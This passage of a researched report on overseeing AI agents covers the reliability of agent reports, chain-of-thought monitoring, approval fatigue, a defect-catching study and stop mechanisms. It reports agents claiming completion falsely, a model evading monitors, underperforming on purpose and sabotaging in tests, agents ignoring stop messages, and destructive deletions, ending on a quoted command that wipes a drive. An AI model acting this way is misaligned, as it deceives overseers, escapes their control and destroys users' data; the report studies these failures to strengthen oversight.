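Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of how well coding agents build and improve other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. This is a small sample, and if one in ten such admissions were wrong, a set of 21 would still contain no errors about one time in nine. An agent that admits a failure can also be wrong about other facts, as when Lemkin's agent admitted the deletion but was wrong about the rollback.

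Software can do some of the checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the preceding record. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%. The detector depends on a complete record, so it doesn't help with actions that nobody logged.

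### Can an overseer rely on written reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Passi and Singh consider this chain of thought a poor substitute for a proper record, because it can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Davies and Bearman call monitoring this reasoning one of the most valuable tools for overseeing advanced AI.

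These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of text. Passi and Singh discuss explanations that a user reads afterwards to find out why an agent did something, which need to be correct. Davies and Bearman discuss the raw text that the model produces while it works, which an automated monitor can search for signs of misconduct. Patchy reasoning can still help the monitor if it sometimes reveals a problem that the actions alone would not. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) makes a corresponding distinction in its title between faithful reasoning, which reflects the computation behind the answer, and monitorable reasoning, which a monitor can use.

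Davies and Bearman list three ways in which reasoning can be unfaithful. The model may reach an answer first and then write a justification for it. It may need to produce the text to compute the answer, even though the words don't describe the computation. It may also encode information in its choice or order of words, which an ordinary reader would not notice.

In 2026, developers reported that their models' written reasoning was becoming less useful for monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without alerting the monitors. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in the reasoning.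 Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind also described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning remains legible.

The evasion results come mostly from tests that asked for evasion, so they show what Astra can do when instructed, not what it does in ordinary work. But they make its other results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This could be because it behaved better or because its reasoning revealed less to the monitor. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note that readers should interpret its alignment results alongside the limitations of its monitoring.

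Few overseers outside the AI companies are likely to see a model's raw reasoning. Competitors could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. For these reasons, Davies and Bearman recommend giving access only to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and governments. Under their proposal, a company like PocketOS would still depend on whatever the developer's monitor passed on.

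### Records split between agents and organisations

An overseer can draw the wrong conclusion from a set of records even when each one is accurate. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent submitted a fix to a live system and reported that the system was "deployed and healthy". The system was healthy, but it was still running the previous version. The agent had combined a record of the fix with a health check of the old version. If both records had included the version number, and the agent had quoted both numbers in its report, the mismatch would have been obvious.

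Groups of agents make such connections harder to trace. Passi and Singh note that the evidence is scattered across plans, tool calls, messages and stored memory. Even with all of it, a user may be unable to work out why one agent treated another's answer as authoritative.

When an agent's work involves several companies, there may be no single overseer with access to all the records. The PocketOS deletion involved a coding tool from one company, a model from another and a cloud host from a third. *When Agents Act Unwatched* considers an office agent that works through several web applications. A change in one application may still be reversible after another has sent a message about it. A colleague or customer may notice that a record has changed without learning that an agent changed it.

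The paper proposes giving each action an identifier that follows it from system to system, and notifying the people the action affects. This requires companies to agree on a common format and to let others search their records. Passi and Singh advise organisations to make access to incident logs a condition of adopting an agent, so that they don't rely on the vendor's goodwill after something goes wrong.

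### What an overseer needs before, during and after an action

What information would have helped the overseer in these cases depends on when they needed it. The example in the table is an agent that books flights, and the last column gives the closest match among the three oversight practices that Passi and Singh describe.

| Moment | What the overseer needs | Example | Closest practice |
|---|---|---|---|
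| **Before** | The action's scope and whether anyone can reverse it | The travellers, flights and final price, and whether the tickets are refundable | Steering |
| **During** | The current state and the next step | The outbound flight is booked; payment for the return is next | Real-time monitoring |
| **Afterwards** | A record that does not depend on the agent's own report | A confirmation that the airline sends straight to the overseer | Post-hoc auditing |

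Steering is the loosest match. Passi and Singh use the term for what people do before a run begins, such as limiting the agent's access and giving it context. Most of the information involved goes from the person to the agent. But the overseer needs information from the agent before each consequential action, and there can be many in a single run. A prompt such as "shall I proceed?" isn't enough, because it leaves out what the traveller is about to pay for.

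Passi and Singh want displays for monitoring during a run to be "actionable, not exhaustive". A researcher at the biology laboratory had a simple check of this kind. A fly's left and right legs alternate when it walks, so he plotted the positions of two leg tips and looked for two waves moving in opposition. If they didn't alternate, something had already gone wrong in the analysis, and he could see this at a glance without reading any of the agent's steps.

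Such a check catches only the errors that its designer anticipated. Two programming languages used in the laboratory number items differently, one from zero and the other from one. An agent that overlooks this can shift every label by one video frame while the plot still looks plausible. The laboratory therefore still needs to audit the work afterwards.

Researchers and companies discuss auditing more than any other practice, according to Passi and Singh. They also find that builders put most effort into ways to intervene and neglect what users need to know and see. Adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what an agent has done.

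### Would more logging solve the problem?

One response to all these failures is to log everything. This would help in cases like the Hugging Face attack, because people can't review actions that weren't recorded, but even a complete log can fail to inform anyone.

Passi and Singh give an example of how much text agents can produce. Five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The log ran to 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. A person could probably answer the question in less time with a list of birthplaces and a map.

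Full logs also collect private messages, passwords and details of colleagues' work. SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI's internal monitor for coding agents reads whole conversations but shows staff only those that look problematic, partly to protect privacy. So staff never see the conversations the monitor wrongly clears, unless someone also reviews a sample of the cleared ones.

Logs of an agent's actions may also never reach anyone with the power to act on them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found that 37 clearly described monitoring or recording the agent's actions. Only six clearly described a pause or check before a consequential action. One person did most of the classification, and many of the documents had other purposes, so these numbers reflect what people publish rather than which safeguards exist. The numbers are consistent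 with the paper's argument that records of agents' actions mainly help developers find faults and evaluators score tasks.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes the central problem of overseeing agents as allocating attention. A practical arrangement is to keep the full record under restricted access and give each person who has to act a short summary of what they need from it. An operator needs current warnings, while a customer whose booking has changed needs to know what changed, which organisation is responsible and how to get it corrected.

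A short view may again leave out the decisive step, so each one should link to the full record of the action, where a reader with doubts can check it. The agent that took the action should not decide what goes into the view. In the Cowork case, the agent would have described the folder as empty.

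## Why do people miss problems that they could have seen?

A clear record of an agent's work helps only if somebody looks at the right part of it and recognises what is wrong. Lovable offers an agent that builds web applications from plain-language descriptions. In February 2026, the entrepreneur Taimur Khan examined one of these applications, an education tool featured on Lovable's showcase page. Its access check blocked people who had logged in and gave anonymous visitors full access. The application exposed 18,697 user records, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*. Anyone who had tried the application both logged in and logged out could have discovered the mistake.

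Wang and colleagues use this case as an example of an undetected failure and write that the flaw shipped in more than 170 applications. They seem to have merged two cases, because The Next Web reports the backwards check in only one application. The larger number comes from a May 2025 study, which found that 170 of 1,645 Lovable applications let anyone see personal information. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry in a register of software flaws, attributes that exposure to inadequate rules about which database rows a visitor may read or change. Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that its customers accept responsibility for protecting their applications' data. Slashdot's *The Hottest New Vibe Coding Startup May Be a Sitting Duck* notes that the people who ran the study worked for Replit, a competitor. About a tenth of the sampled applications had a serious problem that their owners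 had missed or left alone, but nothing suggests that the backwards check was common.

Wang and colleagues found undetected failures in 152 of their 695 incidents, 114 at low autonomy and 38 at high autonomy. At low autonomy, the error was usually in a finished piece of work. Deloitte, for example, delivered a A$440,000 report to an Australian government department with invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An outside academic spotted the errors after publication. At high autonomy, the agent can take further steps based on an error before anyone checks. The counts omit failures that nobody noticed.

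### What reliable machines do to the people who watch them

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, examined this problem long before AI agents existed. Several of their findings apply to people who supervise agents.

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens, declines when a machine works well for a long time. Wang and colleagues describe a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months and praised it in videos. On his last trip, which ended when the car drove under a lorry, Autopilot was on for 37 of 41 minutes. His hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of those 37 minutes, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. People who oversee software agents may not even face the screen. One of 12 regular AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) scrolled through YouTube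 while a coding agent worked in the background.

Automation bias can affect people who are paying attention. They accept the machine's suggestion as evidence and don't look for other evidence. An overseer may read a command carefully, read the agent's explanation of why it is safe, and approve the command because the explanation sounds right. Seeing the agent's answer first also makes it harder to form an independent one.

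Situation awareness means perceiving and understanding what is going on. An overseer might return after forty minutes to a request to delete a temporary table. She can read the request, but she doesn't know that the agent moved the day's orders into that table while she was away. Programmers describe a milder version of this problem with code they didn't write. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), a developer who wanted to change something as small as a font size spent "quite a bit of time" working out the agent's code.

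In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". A machine that takes over routine work leaves people to handle the rare cases it can't, but deprives them of the practice that would prepare them. As the machine improves, its operator becomes less ready to take over. A developer whose agent writes nearly all the code correctly has to find the one subtle fault that remains, but writes less and less code, and so has fewer chances to learn what such faults look like.

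These effects can reinforce one another. A bored overseer loses track of the work and then has little choice but to believe the agent's explanation.

### An experiment with 36 people and a coding agent

Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people catch an agent's mistakes when they have everything they need to do so. The 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, knew at least basic Python programming. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three.

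The researchers controlled the agent's output so that in each round it wrote one correct function, one with a visible failure and one with a silent defect, in an order that varied between participants. A visible failure made the built-in checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. A silent defect passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, reread the requirements and question the agent. Their code had to pass the checks before they could submit it, but the researchers had told them the checks covered only basic functionality. After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had done.

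The researchers recorded participants' prompts, test runs, edits, typing and cursor movements. Smart glasses tracked where participants looked, and a watch measured their heart activity and breathing. After each task, participants rated their workload, their confidence in the solution and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The rate varied from 8% to 75% between tasks. In the easiest task, the function had to total a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

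The table shows how far participants got in the 71 tasks.

| Where the attempt ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in general ways, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but not the one the code had | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
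| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Laziness explains few of the 43 failures. Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but many of these extra checks could not have exposed the defect. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code. Participants usually succeeded when they tested a risk that followed from the task's requirements (26 of 40 tasks).

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left it in place, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. This is probably because, in both groups, the code usually passed every test the participants had thought of by the time they finished. Someone who never tried a refund had no failed test to make them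 doubt the code. Confidence did not match success noticeably better in the second round, after participants had seen their first-round results.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a more useful sign of whether they had caught a defect, but only when comparing tasks done by the same person. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed it. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though some of the extra time presumably went into repairing it. They spent a larger share of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements, heart activity and breathing did not reliably predict whether someone would catch a defect.

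A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive.

Detection rates could be lower in real work, because two thirds of the agent's solutions were faulty, which gave participants more reason for suspicion than most overseers have. They could also be higher, because nothing depended on the participants' results. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to need much effort.

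### How professional developers decide what to check

Experienced professionals also check selectively. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. They put effort into configuring agents, agreeing on plans with them and reviewing the finished code, but rarely watched an agent while it worked. Some developers noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. The researchers suspect that live monitoring seemed unnecessary because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly.

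Developers used shortcuts to get through the review. Many treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it then did. This saves a lot of reading, but an agent can depart from its plan, much as GPT-5.6 Sol departed from its instructions when it couldn't find the machines its user had named. A developer who helped write a good plan may be especially inclined to assume that the code matches it.

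Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. In the experiment with 36 people, the supplied checks caught none of the silent defects. One developer accepted that this shortcut is only as reliable as the tests, and argued that people should take full responsibility for the test cases and that nobody would then need to read the code.

Others skimmed the agent's summaries and changes for anything odd, which catches missing files more reliably than subtle logic errors. Developers who knew little about a subject tended to trust the agent. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if the answers agreed, which helps only if the agents don't make the same mistake.

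Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, and their interviews partly support this. Developers adjusted their effort to the stakes: one read and approved every line that would become part of a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Repeating a full review also takes a lot of work, and developers may have to do it each time an agent fixes a fault, because the agent may change other parts of the code. However, the study relied on the developers' own accounts and did not measure how many faults their shortcuts let through.

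### Approval fatigue

An agent that asks permission for every step requires people to make many small decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to act but reject 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

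The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that many users click through by reflex, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect overseer approves 99.9% of requests. A controlled test provides better evidence. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

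This looks like the decline in vigilance that human factors research predicts, though the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic published the result to support a change that removes most of these requests. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, which could have lowered the detection rate. But even if people protecting their own data did three times as well, they would still miss more than half of such commands.

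In an invented example, an overseer receives 400 requests in a working day and spends five seconds on each. One request in 1,000 is harmful, and the overseer catches 60% of the harmful ones.

**time spent = 400 × 5 seconds ≈ 33 minutes a day**

**harmful actions let through = 400 × 0.001 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.16 a day**

One harmful action gets through about every six days. If the overseer caught only 13.6%, as the testers did, one would get through about every three days. Slowing down helps, but spending ten seconds on each request would take 67 minutes a day. Even if this raised detection to 80%, a harmful action would still get through about every 12 days.

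In a five-day week, this overseer sees 2,000 requests, two of which are harmful. Approving without thinking is therefore correct 1,998 times and saves a few seconds each time, so people are likely to learn to do it.

Many users reduce the number of permission requests they receive. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point used a mode that skips permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. For these users, the approval step has partly or wholly disappeared, even though the product still offers it.

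### Does using agents make people worse at overseeing them?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". To supervise an agent, a person has to seek evidence, consider alternatives and know the subject well enough to notice anomalies. People keep these abilities by using them, but an agent takes over much of the work that exercises them. On this view, the longer people rely on an agent, the less able they are to oversee it. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, in which developers train new models on the reactions of overseers who have become less critical.

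The evidence for short-term decline is fairly good. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, and older research on automation found similar effects. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers' reports about their own work and studies of other uses of AI, such as one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Some of the developers' reports come from the interview study of 17 developers that Passi co-wrote. The incident record adds little, because Wang and colleagues found unhealthy dependency in only five high-autonomy incidents, including the Tesla crash. A direct test would measure the same people's ability to find faults before and after months of working with agents.

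A counterargument is that experienced users supervise differently rather than worse. In February 2026, Anthropic published data on how people use Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with roughly 750 sessions of experience, as The Decoder reports. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to The Greek Courier's copy of the report, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic interprets this as users no longer approving each step and instead intervening when something needs attention. The Decoder is less favourable, noting that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often.

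These figures can't show whether experienced users supervise well. Users who approve each step can stop the agent by refusing, but once they turn approvals off, they have to interrupt it. Interruptions could therefore become more frequent even if nobody paid closer attention. An interruption also doesn't show that the user caught a mistake, since they may only have wanted to add a detail. Judging how well experienced users supervise would require knowing how many harmful actions they let through.

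The experiment with 36 people offers a little evidence against both positions. Participants who often delegated work to AI agents were neither better nor worse at fixing silent defects than those who seldom did, but programming skill did make a difference. The experiment compared people at one moment, so it can't show what years of use would do, but it suggests that losing programming skill would matter most. If working with agents makes people worse programmers, it will probably make them worse overseers of coding agents too. One user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed already felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI.

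### Which remedies have worked in tests?

The largest measured improvement came from automating routine approvals. Anthropic's automated check refused 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw. The testers refused only six of the commands that the check allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. In the invented example, an automated check with this detection rate would let one harmful action through about every 23 days and take none of the overseer's time.

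These commands were clearly dangerous, but real misconduct can be harder to recognise. The check blocked only 7% of the internal research model's break-ins. A detection rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, because a check that refused every command would catch all the dangerous ones. At Gusto, a company that uses the check, about 10% of sessions included a refusal, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of those refusals were mistaken.

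Data from real use are consistent with the controlled test but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severely harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

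People could also review only what an automated check flags. Suppose a check flags 89% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones (the 1% is an invented figure). Of 400 requests a day, the overseer would see four or five, and about one in 12 of these would be harmful. Spending five minutes on each would take about 22 minutes, less than the original 33. Each request would also deserve attention, so the overseer might be slower to start approving requests by reflex. But the overseer would never see the harmful requests that the check failed to flag.

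Feedback on past mistakes may help people notice problems. In the experiment with 36 people, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results. They did not check more often, but more of them recognised the defect when they did. The experiment had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement. One participant also said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap, and that suspicion could fade in ordinary work. An organisation could maintain it by planting harmless test failures among an overseer's requests. Dissanayake and colleagues did not test this, and their results suggest that a single failure might keep people alert for only one task.

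Participants did much better when they tested for specific risks than when they checked more generally. Better programmers may already know which risks to test, so prompting everyone to test for specific risks might not produce the same gain. The researchers suggest that software could show which requirements the tests haven't covered and help users design tests for them. This would have pointed participants to the refunds, but nobody has yet measured whether it works.

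Asking people to make fewer, larger decisions is also promising. Claude Code users reject plans about 13 times as often as single actions, which suggests that they engage with the plans. But they may reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that they notice dangerous plans.

Mitchell and colleagues propose deliberate pauses at important moments, displays that help people regain situation awareness, training to recognise fatigue, rotation of overseers, and work that preserves their skills. These ideas draw on older research about automation and still need trials with people who oversee agents. Some may conflict. Rotation, for example, brings in a rested overseer who knows less about what the agent has done so far.

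Automated checks also recreate Bainbridge's irony. Claude Code returns to manual approval if its check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The user, who may not have reviewed a request for hours, then has to judge the actions of an agent that the check has just blocked several times.

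## Why can a person who sees the problem fail to stop or undo it?

In February 2026, Summer Yue saw an agent deleting her email. She understood what it was doing and told it to stop, but her messages did not work as commands and the agent carried on. Inexperience is an unlikely explanation, since Yue is Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", according to Fortune (2026). Nothing suggests that the agent was resisting her, which would be a separate problem.

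A person can limit an agent's actions beforehand, halt them while the agent runs, or reverse them afterwards, but may be able to do only one of these. For example, someone with a backup can reverse a deletion that happened too fast to halt, but even an instant stop button cannot recall an email the agent has already sent.

The table shows how often each ability was missing in the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues collected. The match in the first column is rough because "insufficient control" also covers people who could not pause an agent. One incident can appear in several rows.

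| Missing ability | Category | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Limit** | Insufficient control | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| **Halt** | No timely intervention | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| **Halt** | Failed intervention or handoff | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| **Reverse** | No effective repair | 42 | 22 | 20 |

Only a lack of timely intervention (the second row) differs sharply between the two levels, appearing in 22% of high-autonomy incidents and 1% of low-autonomy ones. This makes sense because a chatbot's wrong answer usually has no effect until a person acts on it, whereas an agent acts by itself.

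Some of these 60 incidents are probably also awareness failures. In at least two, nobody seems to have seen the problem before the damage was done. One was the nine-second PocketOS deletion. In the other, someone tricked a financial firm's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records, and the firm's log recorded the export only after the data had left.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined what was missing when nobody stopped a harmful AI system. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he retained, nothing stopped the system. This is poor evidence of how well stops work, because a problem that someone stops early is less likely to reach the database. The paper is more useful on causes. Where a stop would have been possible, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic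 and societal harms, such as deepfakes and fraud, and mostly technical for physical harms and agents.

### The OpenClaw inbox

Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can instruct through messaging apps. It ran on a Mac mini in her home, and she was messaging it from her phone. She had asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software shortened the agent's history partway through and lost her instruction, much as in the Tencent experiment.

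Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced a screenshot of what followed. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept running commands to clear out old email. She then ran to the Mac mini and ended the program there.

Wang and colleagues report that by then the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. The number may be right, but the loss may not have been permanent, because the visible command was to "trash" the emails and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent tried to delete them.

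Later changes to OpenClaw suggest why the messages failed. The software compares each message with a list of stop phrases and ends the agent's run if one matches. OpenClaw's (2026) release notes for version 2026.2.24 list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as new stop phrases. "Stop don't do anything" is now on the list too, according to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. Before the list included these phrases, the software probably passed all three messages to the model as ordinary text.

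The phrase still has to be the whole message to count. "Stop deleting my emails" is not on the published list, so it would presumably reach the model as another instruction to interpret. An overseer in a panic is unlikely to remember which wordings work. A stop button that bypasses the model avoids this problem, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends building stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, with system-level privileges.

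### When the stop does not reach the work

An ordinary message can take a long time to affect a running agent. By default, OpenClaw inserts new messages into the current run, which it calls steering. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, any tool already running finishes first, and the model receives the message only before its next decision. One of the commands in Yue's screenshot carried the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If a loop like that runs as a single tool call, even a model that follows every instruction won't receive "stop" until the loop ends. The documentation describes a later version, so this may not be what happened to Yue.

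Steering is a reasonable default because people often write to a running agent to add a detail, and cancelling the run each time would waste work. Replit similarly lets users choose whether a follow-up message steers its agent or waits in a queue. OpenClaw also has an "interrupt" setting that makes any new message cancel the run, but the user has to choose it beforehand.

Cancelling the run may not be enough, because an agent can start a program that continues in the background after the agent has gone on to other work. OpenClaw's help page advises users to end such a program by asking the agent to run a particular command, so a user who follows this advice depends on the agent to stop something it started.

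If a user stops the current job while others are queued, the next one may begin immediately. OpenClaw's session-wide stop therefore cancels the queued jobs before the active one. Stopping work that is spread over several agents also requires someone to know where all of it is. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls for systems that reliably track every process an agent has started or delegated to others.

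Perez describes stopping an agent by revoking its credentials or by removing its permissions or tools, as well as controls built into the hardware. The table compares these and other places where a person might step in.

| Point of intervention | What it halts | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| **A message to the agent** | Nothing, until the model reads it and complies | Everything, in the meantime |
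| **The agent's run** | The model's next steps | Background programs and other agents it started |
| **The agent's credentials** | New requests that need them | Requests that a service has already accepted |
| **The service that receives the requests** | Work waiting at that service | The agent's work elsewhere |
| **The computer** | Every program running on it | Work on other computers |

The service receiving an agent's requests can stop an attack without controlling the agent. Hugging Face ended the intrusion into its systems before it knew that the agents belonged to OpenAI. But some effects remain even after an agent is stopped or blocked. An Australian telecommunications firm's software agent repeatedly sent field technicians out by mistake while staff were trying to stop it. Shutting it down would not have recalled the technicians who had already left.

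While a stop is taking effect, the damage grows:

**damage = harmful actions per minute × minutes until the stop works**

An agent that removes 40 emails a minute will remove 200 if it takes five minutes to stop. If the mail software limits it to four a minute, it will remove only 20 in that time. A limit set beforehand can therefore make up for a slow stop, but it also slows legitimate work. Clearing 10,000 old emails at four a minute would take almost 42 hours. A speed limit also does not help when a single command does all the damage.

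*Distributional AGI Safety* suggests giving some automated safety systems permission to stop agents, because these systems can react faster than people. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that kill switches will work well for agents, because someone has to anticipate and specify the events that trigger the switch. This is a good objection to automatic stops in unfamiliar situations, but a weaker one to a stop button that a person can press for any reason, even though the person is slower.

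### Who can press the button, and what else it switches off

The person who sees the problem may not have the right to intervene. OpenClaw accepts a stop command only from authorised users. This is a sensible way to prevent people in a group chat from cancelling each other's work, but a colleague who notices a mistake may have to find an authorised user first. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agent products, uses a scale of autonomy on which the user at the highest level is an observer with no means of involvement. If such an agent has a stop control, someone other than the user has to operate it.

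Physical access can matter as much as formal rights. A German man's Alexa speaker began playing music at full volume at 2 am while he was away, and he could not stop it from his phone. His neighbours called the police, who entered the flat and unplugged it. Wang and colleagues found that people who regained control generally did so from outside the interface they used to give instructions. An organisation that runs agents would benefit from finding out in advance who can physically reach the hardware and switch it off.

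Someone can also have a working stop button and the right to press it, and still not do so. Perez describes a man who fell on an escalator at a Massachusetts station in February 2026 and became trapped as his shirt tightened around his throat. People passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, although anyone present could have pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Organisations can fail in a similar way. Raftari reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected its agents scanning for ways into other systems on 27 June 2026, but the company did not stop the evaluation.

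Overseers have a better reason to hesitate when the only control switches off everything. Figma's design tool kept reproducing Apple's weather app, so Figma disabled the whole feature. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and did not fully restore access until 1 July. That order concerned access to models rather than a misbehaving agent, but it shows how a restriction meant for some users can cut off all of them when there is no narrower control.

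A blunt control also delays the decision to use it. Stopping is worthwhile when

**chance of harm > cost of stopping ÷ cost of the harm**

Suppose an overseer fears a harm that would cost $50,000. If stopping means shutting down a service at a cost of $10,000, she should wait until the chance of harm exceeds 20%. If she can pause the one suspicious agent for $500, she should act once the chance exceeds 1%. The cheaper control lets her respond to a faint warning sign, which may give her enough time to prevent the harm.

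For this reason, the Singapore Consensus recommends graduated controls that let overseers slow an agent down, pause it, isolate it or shut it off completely. It also recommends that overseers be able to redirect an agent without ending the whole task. Restarting needs as much planning as stopping, because an overseer who expects a long and uncertain recovery will be slower to act on a suspicion. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls for safe ways to resume work after an unwarranted stop. The law offers little guidance on stopping or restarting. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may restart.

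### When stopping halfway does more harm than finishing

In a chemical plant, an abrupt shutdown can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the process down in a set order. Agents can create similar situations in software. Suppose an agent replacing a database password has to change it first in the database and then in the settings of the company's website. If the overseer stops the agent between these two steps, the website can no longer reach its data.

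The overseer should stop the agent at once only if

**harm expected before the next safe point > harm of stopping here**

Suppose an agent is changing a password in two steps, and stopping it between them would cause an outage that takes half an hour to fix. At $200 a minute, the outage would cost $6,000. The remaining step takes ten seconds, so it's probably better to let the agent finish, even if the password change was a mistake. But if the agent is also deleting customer records that have no backup, the person overseeing it should stop it and accept the outage.

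Nobody can work out when it is harmless to stop an agent in the time available. The designer can do most of this work beforehand by identifying points where stopping is harmless and providing two controls, one that halts the agent at the next such point and one that halts it immediately. Machinery standards already distinguish between cutting a machine's power at once and bringing it to a controlled stop first.

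Another solution is to prevent an interruption from leaving changes dangerously half-finished. Many databases can group several changes into a transaction, so either all take effect or none do. An overseer can then interrupt partway through and the old data remain intact. This works well inside a single database but is much harder when a task involves a bank payment and an email, because the two systems share no transaction.

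The EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system, when stopped, halt "in a safe state", but Perez notes that the Act does not define a safe state. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a rollback also needs a safe state to return to, and that an agent's irreversible actions may leave none.

### The Antigravity deletion

On 27 November 2025, a user known as Tassos M. asked Google's coding tool, Antigravity, to clear a project's cache, which holds temporary files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026), the agent ran this command:

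`rmdir /s /q d:\`

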